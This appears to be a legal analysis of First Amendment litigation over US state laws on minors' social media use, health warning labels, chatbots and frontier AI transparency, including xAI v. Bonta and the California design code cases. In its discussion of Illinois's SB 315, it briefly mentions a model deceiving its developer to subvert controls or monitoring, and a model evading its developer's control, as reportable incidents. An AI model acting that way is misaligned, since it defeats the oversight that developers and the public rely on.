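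Judge Eric Clay thought strict scrutiny applied because deciding which sites Ohio's law covers requires looking at their content. Officials may consider a site's subject matter, its music and whether it features celebrities who appeal to children, and the law exempts sites where users only comment on news or review products. He nonetheless found that the law survived strict scrutiny. In his view, protecting children's health is a compelling interest, and involving a parent directly addresses the harm of children using social media unsupervised. He also accepted the state's narrow reading of the law, under which a platform can avoid penalties by not requiring users to agree to a contract.

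Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio without deciding whether the law was constitutional. She held that NetChoice had not produced the evidence that *Moody* requires for a facial challenge. Regulating a curated feed may raise different questions from regulating direct messages, and the record did not show how much of each the law covered. NetChoice had agreed to skip the usual exchange of evidence, and after *Moody* it told the trial judge that the record was complete.

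Judge Kevin Ritz, dissenting, agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied but thought the law failed it. He would have kept the injunction for NetChoice's members only.

Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice cannot assert the rights of its members' young users. Clay thought that because the companies profit from minors, their interests conflict with those of the children they claimed to speak for. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls this conclusion an outlier because numerous other courts have let NetChoice assert users' rights. Within the Sixth Circuit, it will be the hardest part of the ruling for NetChoice to overcome, since better evidence about platforms would not change it. A teenager, or a parent on the teenager's behalf, could still sue.

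Calvert's other main objection concerns evidence of harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 video game case, the Supreme Court required California to show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection" between social media and problems such as depression, based on a 2023 advisory by the U.S. Surgeon General and other research. He thought Ohio had stronger evidence than California and was targeting the effects of social media use in general rather than a type of content.

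Some of Ohio's evidence went beyond correlation. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, which let researchers compare students with and without it. They found its arrival was associated with a 9% rise in depression and a 12% rise in anxiety over baseline. In a randomized trial, people who deactivated a social media account for four weeks felt better. But the first study was of college students and the second of young adults and adults, while Ohio's law covers children under 16. Even according to the advisory, most of the research is correlational and results vary. Calvert is right that this evidence would probably not have satisfied the Court in *Brown*.

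According to *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent* (So, 2026), NetChoice indicated that it would appeal. Tennessee's parental-consent law, which is also before the Sixth Circuit, has stayed in force because the trial judge refused an injunction in June 2025.

### The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits

States have also benefited from stays, which suspend an injunction and let the state enforce its law while an appeals court decides whether the injunction was right.

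The Fifth Circuit stayed the second Mississippi injunction on July 17, 2025, and the Supreme Court left the stay in place on August 14 without explaining why. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was likely unconstitutional, but he agreed with the outcome because he thought NetChoice had not shown that the harm to its members while the case continued outweighed the benefits to the state (Howe 2025, *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children's access to social media*). The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on February 2, 2026.

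The same court stayed another injunction on May 28, 2026, this one against a Texas law that requires app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Emergency requests to undo that stay were pending at the Supreme Court in June.

On November 25, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit stayed a trial judge's June order blocking Florida's social media law. The law bars children under 14 from holding accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. Florida's attorney general has promised to enforce it aggressively, according to Loeb & Loeb. Georgia's appeal is before the same court.

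A stay is weaker evidence than a ruling on the merits about whether a law violates the First Amendment, as Kavanaugh's opinion shows. But platforms in Mississippi and Florida have to comply now, just as they would if the laws had been upheld.

### Warning labels

Health warnings raise a different problem because they make a company deliver a message. States want courts to treat the warnings as factual disclosures and apply lenient Zauderer review. NetChoice argues that the warnings express the state's opinion.

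Courts have sided with the challengers so far. The Fifth Circuit struck down the health warnings in Texas's law on sexual websites, and on November 6, 2025, a federal judge in Colorado blocked that state's law on social media warnings. Colorado has appealed to the Tenth Circuit.

Three more label laws are in litigation. One, in Minnesota, requires a mental health warning at the login page, and NetChoice has urged the court to reject the state's effort to preserve it (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*). A suit against another, California's AB 56, followed in October 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*).

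On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, over a law due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The law requires social media platforms with potentially addictive features (CNA, *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*, 2026) to show warnings repeatedly (EconoTimes, *NetChoice Challenges New York's Social Media Warning Law Before 2027 Start*, 2026). The warnings appear unless the platform reasonably determines that a user is over 17, so many adults will probably see them too (*Tech group challenges New York's social media warning law*, 2026). In NetChoice's announcement, Foster describes the messages as scripted by the state (*NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). The complaint relies on the Colorado injunction (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

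The outcome may depend on the wording of each label. A statement that social media causes depression in teenagers would be hard to call uncontroversial, because the Surgeon General's advisory describes the research as mostly correlational and says some young people benefit. A label that reported only an association and mentioned the uncertainty would be easier to defend. Connecticut's mixed statute also requires a health warning, so these cases are more relevant to it than the parental-consent cases are.

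### Companion chatbots

The main tallies of these cases include no decided challenge to a companion chatbot law. NetChoice's list had 27 cases in mid-November 2026, none labeled as a chatbot case. But a developer or another trade group could have filed a suit that isn't on that list.

Courts have barely begun to address whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a Florida teenager who killed himself sued for damages and did not challenge a statute. The trial judge declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but left the question open.

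If chatbot replies are protected speech, the social media cases suggest which rules are most vulnerable to challenge. A court could well uphold a required notice that the user is talking to software under Zauderer review, because the notice states a plain fact. A duty to prevent conversations that encourage suicide or eating disorders resembles the Arkansas law on harmful algorithms, which a judge has blocked. The state would have a better argument for regulating a chatbot, because the company's own product generates the harmful text, whereas a feed only passes on what another user wrote. But the rule would still restrict speech based on its content.

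### How advocates and critics read the rulings

Johnson, who advises the child-safety group Common Sense Media and filed a brief for it supporting California, draws lessons for legislators from the two Ninth Circuit rulings. She recommends defining the businesses a law covers by their audience or design features, not by what they publish. She also recommends that age checks protect privacy, that lawmakers distinguish checks that trigger protections from checks that restrict access to content, and that they avoid or define phrases like "best interests of children". Common Sense Media (2025) called the SB 976 decision a victory for kids and their families. Ohio's attorney general, Andy Wilson, welcomed the Sixth Circuit's ruling as a win for families (Ohio Attorney General, *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case*, 2026).

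Civil-liberties groups and writers argue that these laws take rights away from children and adults. FIRE, a free-speech group that filed a brief in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, objects that Ohio's law makes everyone prove their age to use social media. Masnick and Gellis point out that Clay gave one sentence to the difficulty of verifying that an adult is a child's parent. They also worry about gay and transgender teenagers whose parents disapprove of them. They write that the Surgeon General's report describes social media as a lifeline for such children, and that a consent rule lets those parents keep them off it.

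The two camps are partly talking about different laws. Johnson writes that laws that use age estimation to restrict social media access raise different constitutional questions from privacy and design rules. Her optimism therefore fits SB 976 much better than Ohio's law, and the critics' strongest points are about consent requirements that keep a child off a platform altogether. A reasoned appellate decision now supports rules on feeds and default settings, while the support for parental-consent laws comes from a split panel and some stays.

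### Outcomes as of June 2026

The table covers the 17 state laws on minors' social media use in Loeb & Loeb's June 2026 survey. The count below the table includes each law once, however many suits it has drawn, and is based on the latest court order. It leaves out app-store laws and design codes.

| Law | Main rule | Latest order | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas SB 396 | Age checks, parental consent | Permanent injunction, March 2025 | Blocked |
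| Arkansas Act 900 | Revised age checks | Preliminary injunction, April 2026 | Blocked |
| Arkansas Act 901 | Ban on harmful algorithms | Preliminary injunction, December 2025 | Blocked |
| California SB 976 | Feed limits, private accounts | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | Mostly in force |
| Colorado HB 24-1136 | Health warnings | Preliminary injunction, November 2025 | Blocked |
| Florida HB 3 | Minimum age, parental consent | Eleventh Circuit stay, November 2025 | In force |
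| Georgia SB 351 | Age checks, parental consent | Preliminary injunction, June 2025 | Blocked |
| Louisiana SB 162 | Age checks, account limits | Permanent injunction, December 2025 | Blocked |
| Mississippi HB 1126 | Age checks, parental consent | Supreme Court left stay in place, August 2025 | In force |
| Nebraska LB 383 | Age checks, parental consent | None; suit filed May 2026 | Due to start July 1 |
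| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Feed and notification limits | None | Awaiting final rules |
| Ohio HB 33 (social media section) | Parental consent | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Injunction reversed |
| Tennessee SB 2097 | Age checks, parental consent | Injunction refused, June 2025 | In force |
| Texas HB 18 | Duties toward minors, including content filtering | Preliminary injunctions, August 2024 and February 2025 | Partly blocked |
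| Utah SB 194 | Age checks, default settings | Preliminary injunction, September 2024 | Blocked |
| Utah HB 464 | Liability for harm from algorithmic feeds | District court injunction | Blocked |
| Virginia SB 854 | One-hour daily limit | Preliminary injunction, February 2026 | Blocked |

Courts had blocked ten of the 17 laws in whole or in part. States had prevailed, at least for now, on five: California's, Florida's, Mississippi's, Ohio's and Tennessee's. Courts had not ruled on the other two.

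District judges issued all ten injunctions still in force, and Loeb & Loeb list no appeals court decision on any of them. Four of the five state successes came on appeal. The ten injunctions may therefore overstate how well challengers will do in the end, particularly in Texas and Georgia, because the federal appeals courts covering those states have already let Mississippi and Florida, respectively, enforce their laws during appeals.

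The count may omit a ruling, since Calvert mentions that NetChoice won a similar case in June 2026. It also predates the label suits in California and New York and two other suits from November. One challenges New York's rules on feeds and overnight alerts, which are due to take effect on January 25, 2027 (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). The other challenges Vermont's design code, which takes effect at the beginning of the year. NetChoice argues that the Vermont law demands "proportionate" age checks without making clear what would count as proportionate (Sugue, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, 2026).

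## Can frontier provisions be attacked as compelled speech by themselves?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have no rules on deepfakes, chatbots or social media, but all three require AI developers to publish information. A mixed statute that includes the same requirements therefore carries some First Amendment risk even apart from its speech rules.

The risk varies a lot by duty. Health warnings on social media have done badly in court, partly because the state writes the message. Frontier provisions leave the wording to the developer, which helps states defend them. But some require a developer to write down its own judgment of how dangerous its product is. Since 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has ruled against three California reporting laws at least partly because they made companies give opinions.

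### What the three laws require

Illinois's SB 315 requires the most. According to Akerman, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it defines dangerous levels of capability, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures unreleased model weights. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Part of that report is plain product information, such as intended uses, supported languages and types of output, and the rest summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk.

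An independent auditor with access to unredacted documents must check the developer's compliance every year. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and may not silence or punish employees who disclose a catastrophic danger. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework as well as for failing to publish one, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

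California and New York require frameworks, risk disclosures and incident reports, but no audit. California also protects whistleblowers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three laws. An early print of New York's bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required an annual audit and banned the deployment of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does neither.

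The table lists the duties roughly in order of how much expression they compel, starting with the least.

| Duty | What the developer has to state | Audience | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Nothing about its models | None | California, Illinois |
| Incident report | What happened | Government | All three |
| Product information | Uses, languages, types of output | Public | All three |
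| Audit | An outsider's findings on its compliance | Public and government | Illinois |
| Safety framework | How it assesses and reduces risk | Public | All three |
| Risk summary | Its conclusions about catastrophic risk | Public | All three |

Whistleblower protection is the safest of these because it restricts what an employer does to its staff. Such rules are not automatically safe, though. California's SB 399 barred employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about the employer's political or religious views, and the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against it on October 29, 2026, in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (opinion by Tallman, 2026). The court treated the law as content-based and applied strict scrutiny because the law applied only when the employer had spoken on certain topics. A whistleblower rule depends on what the employee disclosed, and it does not penalize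 an AI company for expressing an opinion. Whistleblower protection is the only kind of frontier provision in Connecticut's mixed statute, so very little of the risk described below applies to that statute.

Incident reports mostly describe past events, but one type of incident in SB 315 requires some interpretation. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two engineers could agree on what a model did but disagree about whether it met that standard.

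### How a court chooses the test

A law that requires a company to publish particular information regulates the content of the company's speech, so courts apply strict scrutiny by default. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that a state can avoid strict scrutiny by persuading the court that the required statement is commercial speech. One of two more lenient tests could then apply.

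The Supreme Court has usually defined commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, as an advertisement does. That definition doesn't fit compelled disclosures well, since a drug company wouldn't choose to advertise side effects. The Ninth Circuit therefore also counts statements that communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), it applied this approach to reports that Oregon required drug makers to file with a state agency, which published everything except trade secrets.

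If the speech is commercial, the court must choose between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* review. A factual and uncontroversial disclosure requirement passes *Zauderer* if it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws reviewed under this test survive. *Central Hudson* also requires a substantial interest, but the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Challengers have their strongest argument on that last requirement, because a company can nearly always propose a shorter report.

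*NIFLA v. Becerra*, the 2018 case about crisis pregnancy centers, made the lenient *Zauderer* review harder to get. California required licensed centers to post a notice about services the state offered, and no one disputed that the state offered them. The Supreme Court still refused to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice was about the state's services, not the centers' own, and those services included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". After *NIFLA*, a company could concede that a disclosure was accurate and still argue that its subject was too controversial for *Zauderer* review.

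The Ninth Circuit at first read "controversial" narrowly. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, because the warning did not force retailers to take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels treated scientific disagreement as controversy too, and on that ground ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate.

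Those cancer cases would be a serious problem for a state that made AI developers publish a warning it had written. Suppose Illinois required every frontier developer to state that its model could help terrorists start a pandemic. Experts disagree about how much current models would help, so a developer could cite the glyphosate case and would probably avoid Zauderer review. SB 315 doesn't prescribe such a warning, so a developer that thinks its model adds nothing to what a terrorist could find in a library may say so, as long as the statement is not false or misleading.

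There is also a dispute about whether Zauderer review applies only to rules against deceptive advertising, where it began. The Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in the 2019 phone case, and other appeals courts agree. Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrower view a minority position. That view would threaten many ordinary disclosure laws if the Supreme Court adopted it.

### Two kinds of report that failed in 2024

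California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how they moderate content in categories chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. X Corp. sued, and the trial judge let the law stand under Zauderer review. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It thought a platform's terms of service and existing moderation policies might well be commercial speech, but reasoned that a company that had to say whether and how it moderates "racism" would reveal its opinion on where legitimate argument ends and racism begins. The court held that such reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail.

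The panel told the trial court to decide whether the reports on controversial categories could be severed from the rest of AB 587. The parties settled in February 2025, before the trial court ruled. California accepted that the category reports were unconstitutional and agreed not to enforce them, while the duty to post terms of service remained. This outcome is mildly encouraging for safety framework requirements, since a framework, like terms of service, is a policy document.

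California's Age-Appropriate Design Code failed over a different kind of report, in which online services had to assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that these reports were not commercial speech because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. The state argued that the reports were confidential, but the panel answered that the First Amendment can apply even when a company discloses something only to the government. A state therefore can't protect a frontier reporting rule from a First Amendment challenge just by keeping the reports confidential.

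Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Design Code reports were less political than those required by AB 587. However, both laws made a company evaluate other people's speech, whether by defining racism or by deciding which posts would harm a child. If the court objected to that, frontier provisions are at little risk, because a developer assessing whether its model could help make nerve gas is evaluating its own product. If the court objected to compelled opinions about harm in general, the provisions are at greater risk. The 2024 decisions can be read either way.

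### The climate rulings of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Neither law concerns social media or AI, which makes the decision more useful for judging frontier provisions. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million, the same revenue threshold as SB 315, to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covered about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

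The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own facilities and from the energy they buy. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they contained facts about a company's operations that investors might want. It applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether Zauderer review was available. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court comparing the reports to "product warnings in capital markets". The court also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

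California lost on the requirement to disclose emissions by third parties, such as suppliers. The court thought these disclosures had too little to do with the reporting company's own operations and transactions to be commercial speech. The requirement also failed strict scrutiny, partly because companies would have to rely on estimates and industry averages.

SB 261 fared worst in court. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy. The court considered these value-laden judgments on a contested political subject. It held the whole law likely unconstitutional, reasoning that the state could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

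The decision is preliminary, and WilmerHale expected further review. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The trial court must decide whether the rule on third-party emissions can be severed. If it can't, the valid parts of SB 253 could be struck down too. A frontier law could face the same problem if a court struck down its risk summaries.

### What does a catastrophic-risk assessment resemble?

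Incident reports look most like the emissions data that California may collect. The theft of a model's weights is a past event in the developer's own operations, and a bank that uses the model for customer service would want to know about it. Product information is even easier to defend. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect disclosures to the product. A list of supported languages is factual and describes the product.

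Safety frameworks should also hold up fairly well against a compelled-speech challenge, because they describe what a company does, much like terms of service. But SB 315 requires a developer to have a framework and lists the topics it must address, whereas the panel in *X Corp.* was discussing policies that platforms already had. AB 587 also listed topics, but a company's answers on them would place it in a political argument. Akerman contrasts those topics with catastrophic risk, where no one seems to dispute that a developer should have a policy.

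A requirement to publish audit reports makes a developer publish somebody else's criticism. This is less of an imposition on speech than it sounds, because the developer doesn't have to agree with the auditor and readers don't take an audit for the company's own opinion. The trade group TechNet objected that private actors would have to make highly subjective determinations because there are no national standards. If that is right, a developer could argue that the findings it has to publish are not purely factual. That argument would weaken as auditors settled on standards.

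Risk summaries are the hardest to classify. A developer that summarizes whether its model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths is predicting something that has never happened. It may have to guess how a stranger would misuse the model and whether its safeguards would hold. This closely resembles what SB 261 requires, and the frontier laws combine assessing a risk with mitigating it almost exactly as the Design Code does. AI risk has also become a political subject since the first of these laws passed, with candidates campaigning on AI and some developers accused of exaggerating the danger.

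Another weakness is that the people most at risk may not be customers, since an attack planned with a chatbot could kill people who have never used one. The Ninth Circuit treated emissions data as commercial because investors could use it, but the third-party emissions rule failed because its link to investors was too weak. A developer could argue that a discussion of nerve gas is irrelevant to someone looking for a coding assistant.

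The states have good answers to much of this. A developer writes about its own model in its own words, using a quantitative definition of catastrophe. It does not have to say how society should respond to AI or whether a particular kind of speech is harmful. Investors have an obvious interest in knowing whether a product could expose the company to liability for a mass killing, and business customers have an obvious interest in knowing whether a model might evade its developer's control. Much of a good risk assessment also reports tests the developer has already run. A model's score on a biology exam is as much a historical fact as a company's emissions last year, although the conclusion that the score makes the model safe to release is not.

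On this comparison, a court in the Ninth Circuit would probably treat incident reports and most of a safety framework as commercial speech, and could rule either way on risk summaries. A legislature could reduce the litigation risk by requiring developers to publish which tests they ran, the results and what they did in response, without requiring an overall judgment. The public would learn less, because raw scores mean little to most readers, but developers could voluntarily add their own interpretation.

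If a court applied strict scrutiny, a state would have no trouble showing that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but narrow tailoring would be harder to show. A developer could argue that voluntary disclosure, as in the SB 261 case, or direct rules on safeguards would be less restrictive alternatives, though a company that objects to describing its safety measures would presumably object more to the state dictating them. California would also want evidence that publishing assessments makes catastrophes less likely. For emissions disclosure it had studies of actual reductions, but nobody can measure a reduction in catastrophes that have not occurred.

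The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been fairly receptive to disclosure requirements. It upheld a labeling requirement for products containing mercury in 2001, and it held in *Volokh v. James* (2025) that requiring a business to state factual, uncontroversial information about its terms of service does not raise the same problem as AB 587. The RAISE Act may therefore fare better than SB 53 against a compelled-speech challenge, though the two are similar.

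### *xAI v. Bonta*

The first major test of compelled disclosure by AI developers concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must cover the data's sources and approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, how it serves the system's purpose, and whether any of it is synthetic (generated for training rather than collected from the world). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since the start of 2022. It is not a frontier provision, because it applies to developers of all sizes and is not aimed at catastrophes.

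xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. He called them high-level and general, OpenAI's particularly so. If California accepts such summaries, it will be hard for xAI to show that compliance requires it to give away anything valuable.

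Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He began from strict scrutiny, as Ninth Circuit precedent requires, but thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models on the market. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to eliminate political bias in AI, and cited a legislative analysis that mentioned bias. Bernal found that the passage reported testimony from a supporter of the bill. The statute itself does not require developers to disclose anything about bias.

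Bernal applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* review. He seemed inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he thought training data was too different from the misleading advertisements for which the Supreme Court had created the *Zauderer* test. Under *Central Hudson*, he concluded that it was too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He therefore denied the injunction, because xAI had to show it was likely to win. He added that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

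This was a narrow victory. If a state defended SB 53 before the same judge, even dry product information would get intermediate scrutiny, and winning the first round would not settle whether the disclosures go too far.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591) and filed its opening brief on May 15, 2026. It argued that the summaries don't propose a transaction and that it has no economic motive to publish them. It compared AB 2013 to AB 587 and said that *Stolfi* does not apply because that case involved reports to an agency, not statements to the public. It also wanted to limit Zauderer review to misleading advertising. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company, now called SpaceXAI, is asking for strict scrutiny and argues that the law discriminates by viewpoint.

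California replied on July 15 that the law serves an important interest in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports, and that consumers need accurate information when they choose a product. It wants the court to apply the more lenient test that Bernal declined to use.

In a supporting brief, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) answers xAI point by point. It argues that a lack of economic motive proves nothing, because food companies would also prefer not to mention saturated fat. It points out that the agency in *Stolfi* made the reports public, so the distinction between the two cases is weak. It also notes that xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at a February hearing, which makes it awkward for xAI to deny that a summary works like an ingredient list. These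 are good replies, but the brief relies heavily on *Stolfi*, and a request to put that decision on hold was pending at the Supreme Court in July.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, from an organization that more often defends speakers against the government. The brief argues that courts should apply relaxed review to laws promoting accurate information about products, because these laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

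The case also has some bearing on catastrophic risk. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain kinds of training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without disclosure, outsiders can't check whether a developer has removed them. But a high-level summary may be too vague to show this.

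The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, nine days after its climate ruling. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no decision as of November 28. The climate ruling should help California, because the data a developer used for training is a past fact about its own product. But the climate panel deliberately left open whether Zauderer review applies.

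A broad win for xAI would make every frontier law easier to challenge. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's theory would call into question many of the disclosures required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with financial and environmental reporting. If the court held that a summary of training data is not commercial speech, a prediction about bioterrorism could hardly qualify. A win for California would help these laws less than a loss would hurt them, because the court could uphold a requirement to list data sources without approving compulsory risk assessments. If xAI won on trade secrets alone, the ruling would matter less for SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

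Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean toward California. But he worries that companies will keep asking for injunctions, causing transparency laws to stop and start unpredictably. Transformer adds that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue.

### Licensing and other stronger measures

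If a state or Congress went beyond disclosure and required a license before a developer trains or releases a model, the requirement could be challenged as a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that courts would probably protect a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and that a licensing system with proper procedures could survive even if the First Amendment applied. They are much less optimistic about classifying AI research as secret, because courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Most of this is untested in court. New York's abandoned ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models would have raised some of the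 same questions, though a developer would first have had to argue that releasing a model is expression.

### Suits against the frontier laws themselves

No one appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Transformer's July 2026 account of the threat to these laws focused on how a broad ruling for xAI would affect them and mentioned no direct challenge. By then, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months.

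One reason may be that the duties place little burden on the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, and even xAI has a frontier safety framework, dated December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. Opposition to the bill came mainly from trade groups such as the Computer and Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, whose main complaint was about audits. The audits don't begin until 2028, and Akerman expects courts to pay little serious attention to SB 315 before the middle of 2027.

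## Can an attack on one part bring down a whole statute?

A federal trial judge has twice blocked all of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, including rules that nobody had challenged individually, and the Ninth Circuit has twice lifted most of the block. NetChoice, which brought the case, made two arguments that a challenger could also use against a mixed statute. It argued that the coverage definition, which determines which businesses the act applies to, made every duty in the act unconstitutional. It also argued that the legislature would not have passed the rest of the act without a provision that the courts had already blocked. The Ninth Circuit accepted neither argument but did not finally reject either of them.

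### The act and the four rulings

California's legislature passed the act unanimously in 2022, taking its provisions from a British law. It applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size, for example with more than $25 million in annual revenue, if they offer an online service that children under 18 are likely to use. The main duty was to report on risks to children and plan how to reduce them. Businesses must also estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children, and they must clearly signal to a child when someone is tracking the child's location. The act limits how businesses use children's data and bans some uses of "dark patterns", which are designs that undermine a user's ability to choose freely. Penalties are up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 per child for an intentional one.

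NetChoice sued in December 2022, about a year and a half before the act was due to take effect. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole act on September 18, 2023. She thought every provision NetChoice challenged would probably fail even the intermediate test for commercial speech. She also thought the state could not enforce the remaining provisions as the legislature intended without the risk reports.

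The Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* while California's appeal was pending. On August 16, 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against the risk reports because the reports made businesses give opinions about which content could harm children. It also upheld the injunction against several provisions that refer to the reports. It lifted the rest of the injunction because Freeman had not examined how the other challenged provisions applied to all the businesses they cover.

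NetChoice went back to the trial court with a new complaint, and on March 13, 2025, Judge Freeman blocked the whole act again. On March 12, 2026, the same three appeals judges lifted most of that injunction too.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 18, 2023 | District court | Blocked the whole act |
| August 16, 2024 | Ninth Circuit | Kept the block on risk reports and provisions that refer to them; lifted the rest |
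| March 13, 2025 | District court | Blocked the whole act again |
| March 12, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Kept the block on four data rules and the dark-pattern rule; lifted the rest of the second injunction |

These orders stopped California from enforcing rules that no court has found defective on their own. NetChoice never separately attacked the requirement to tell children when someone is tracking them, but the state could not enforce it for most of the 20 months between its planned start, on July 1, 2024, and the latest ruling. California agreed to part of that delay while Freeman considered the second motion.

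### What *Moody* makes a challenger prove

Outside First Amendment cases, a facial challenge normally succeeds only if a law is invalid in every application or has no plainly legitimate sweep. The standard is lower for laws that affect speech, but under *Moody* the challenger must still show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

Suppose a law puts an unconstitutional burden on 300 news sites and social networks. If it covers nothing else, a facial challenge should succeed. If it also covers 3,000 taxi apps, banks and ticket sellers, whose compliance has little to do with speech, the 300 unconstitutional applications probably aren't enough. Courts do not literally count companies, but the challenger has to supply evidence about all 3,300, including businesses it does not represent. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit required such a showing, while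 repeating an earlier admission that it might be "unrealistic". A broad law is therefore harder to defeat on its face than a narrow one that does the same harm to speech.

The challenge to Florida's content moderation law, one of the two cases decided in *Moody*, shows how long this can take. According to Masnick in *moody*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Judge Robert Hinkle first blocked the law in 2021. In June 2026, after the parties had exchanged evidence, he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, although he called the law "literally impossible" to obey.

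A challenger can avoid most of this work if a provision raises the same First Amendment problem wherever it applies. NetChoice won on the risk reports this way because every covered business had to consider whether its service could expose children to harmful content, so evidence about other businesses would not have changed the result. NetChoice tried to use the same approach against the entire act by challenging the coverage definition.

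### The coverage definition

NetChoice reasoned that the act's coverage definition is content-based because a business cannot tell whether children are likely to use its service without looking at the service's content. On this reasoning, every duty in the act would have to survive strict scrutiny, even one unrelated to speech, because the definition applies whenever the act does.

The definition lists six indicators that children are likely to use a service:

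| Indicator | What the business may have to examine |
|---|---|
| A. The service is directed to children, as federal children's privacy law defines that term | Possibly content |
| B. Reliable evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it | Audience data |
| C. It carries advertisements marketed to children | Possibly content |
| D. It is substantially similar to a service that meets indicator B | The other service and its audience |
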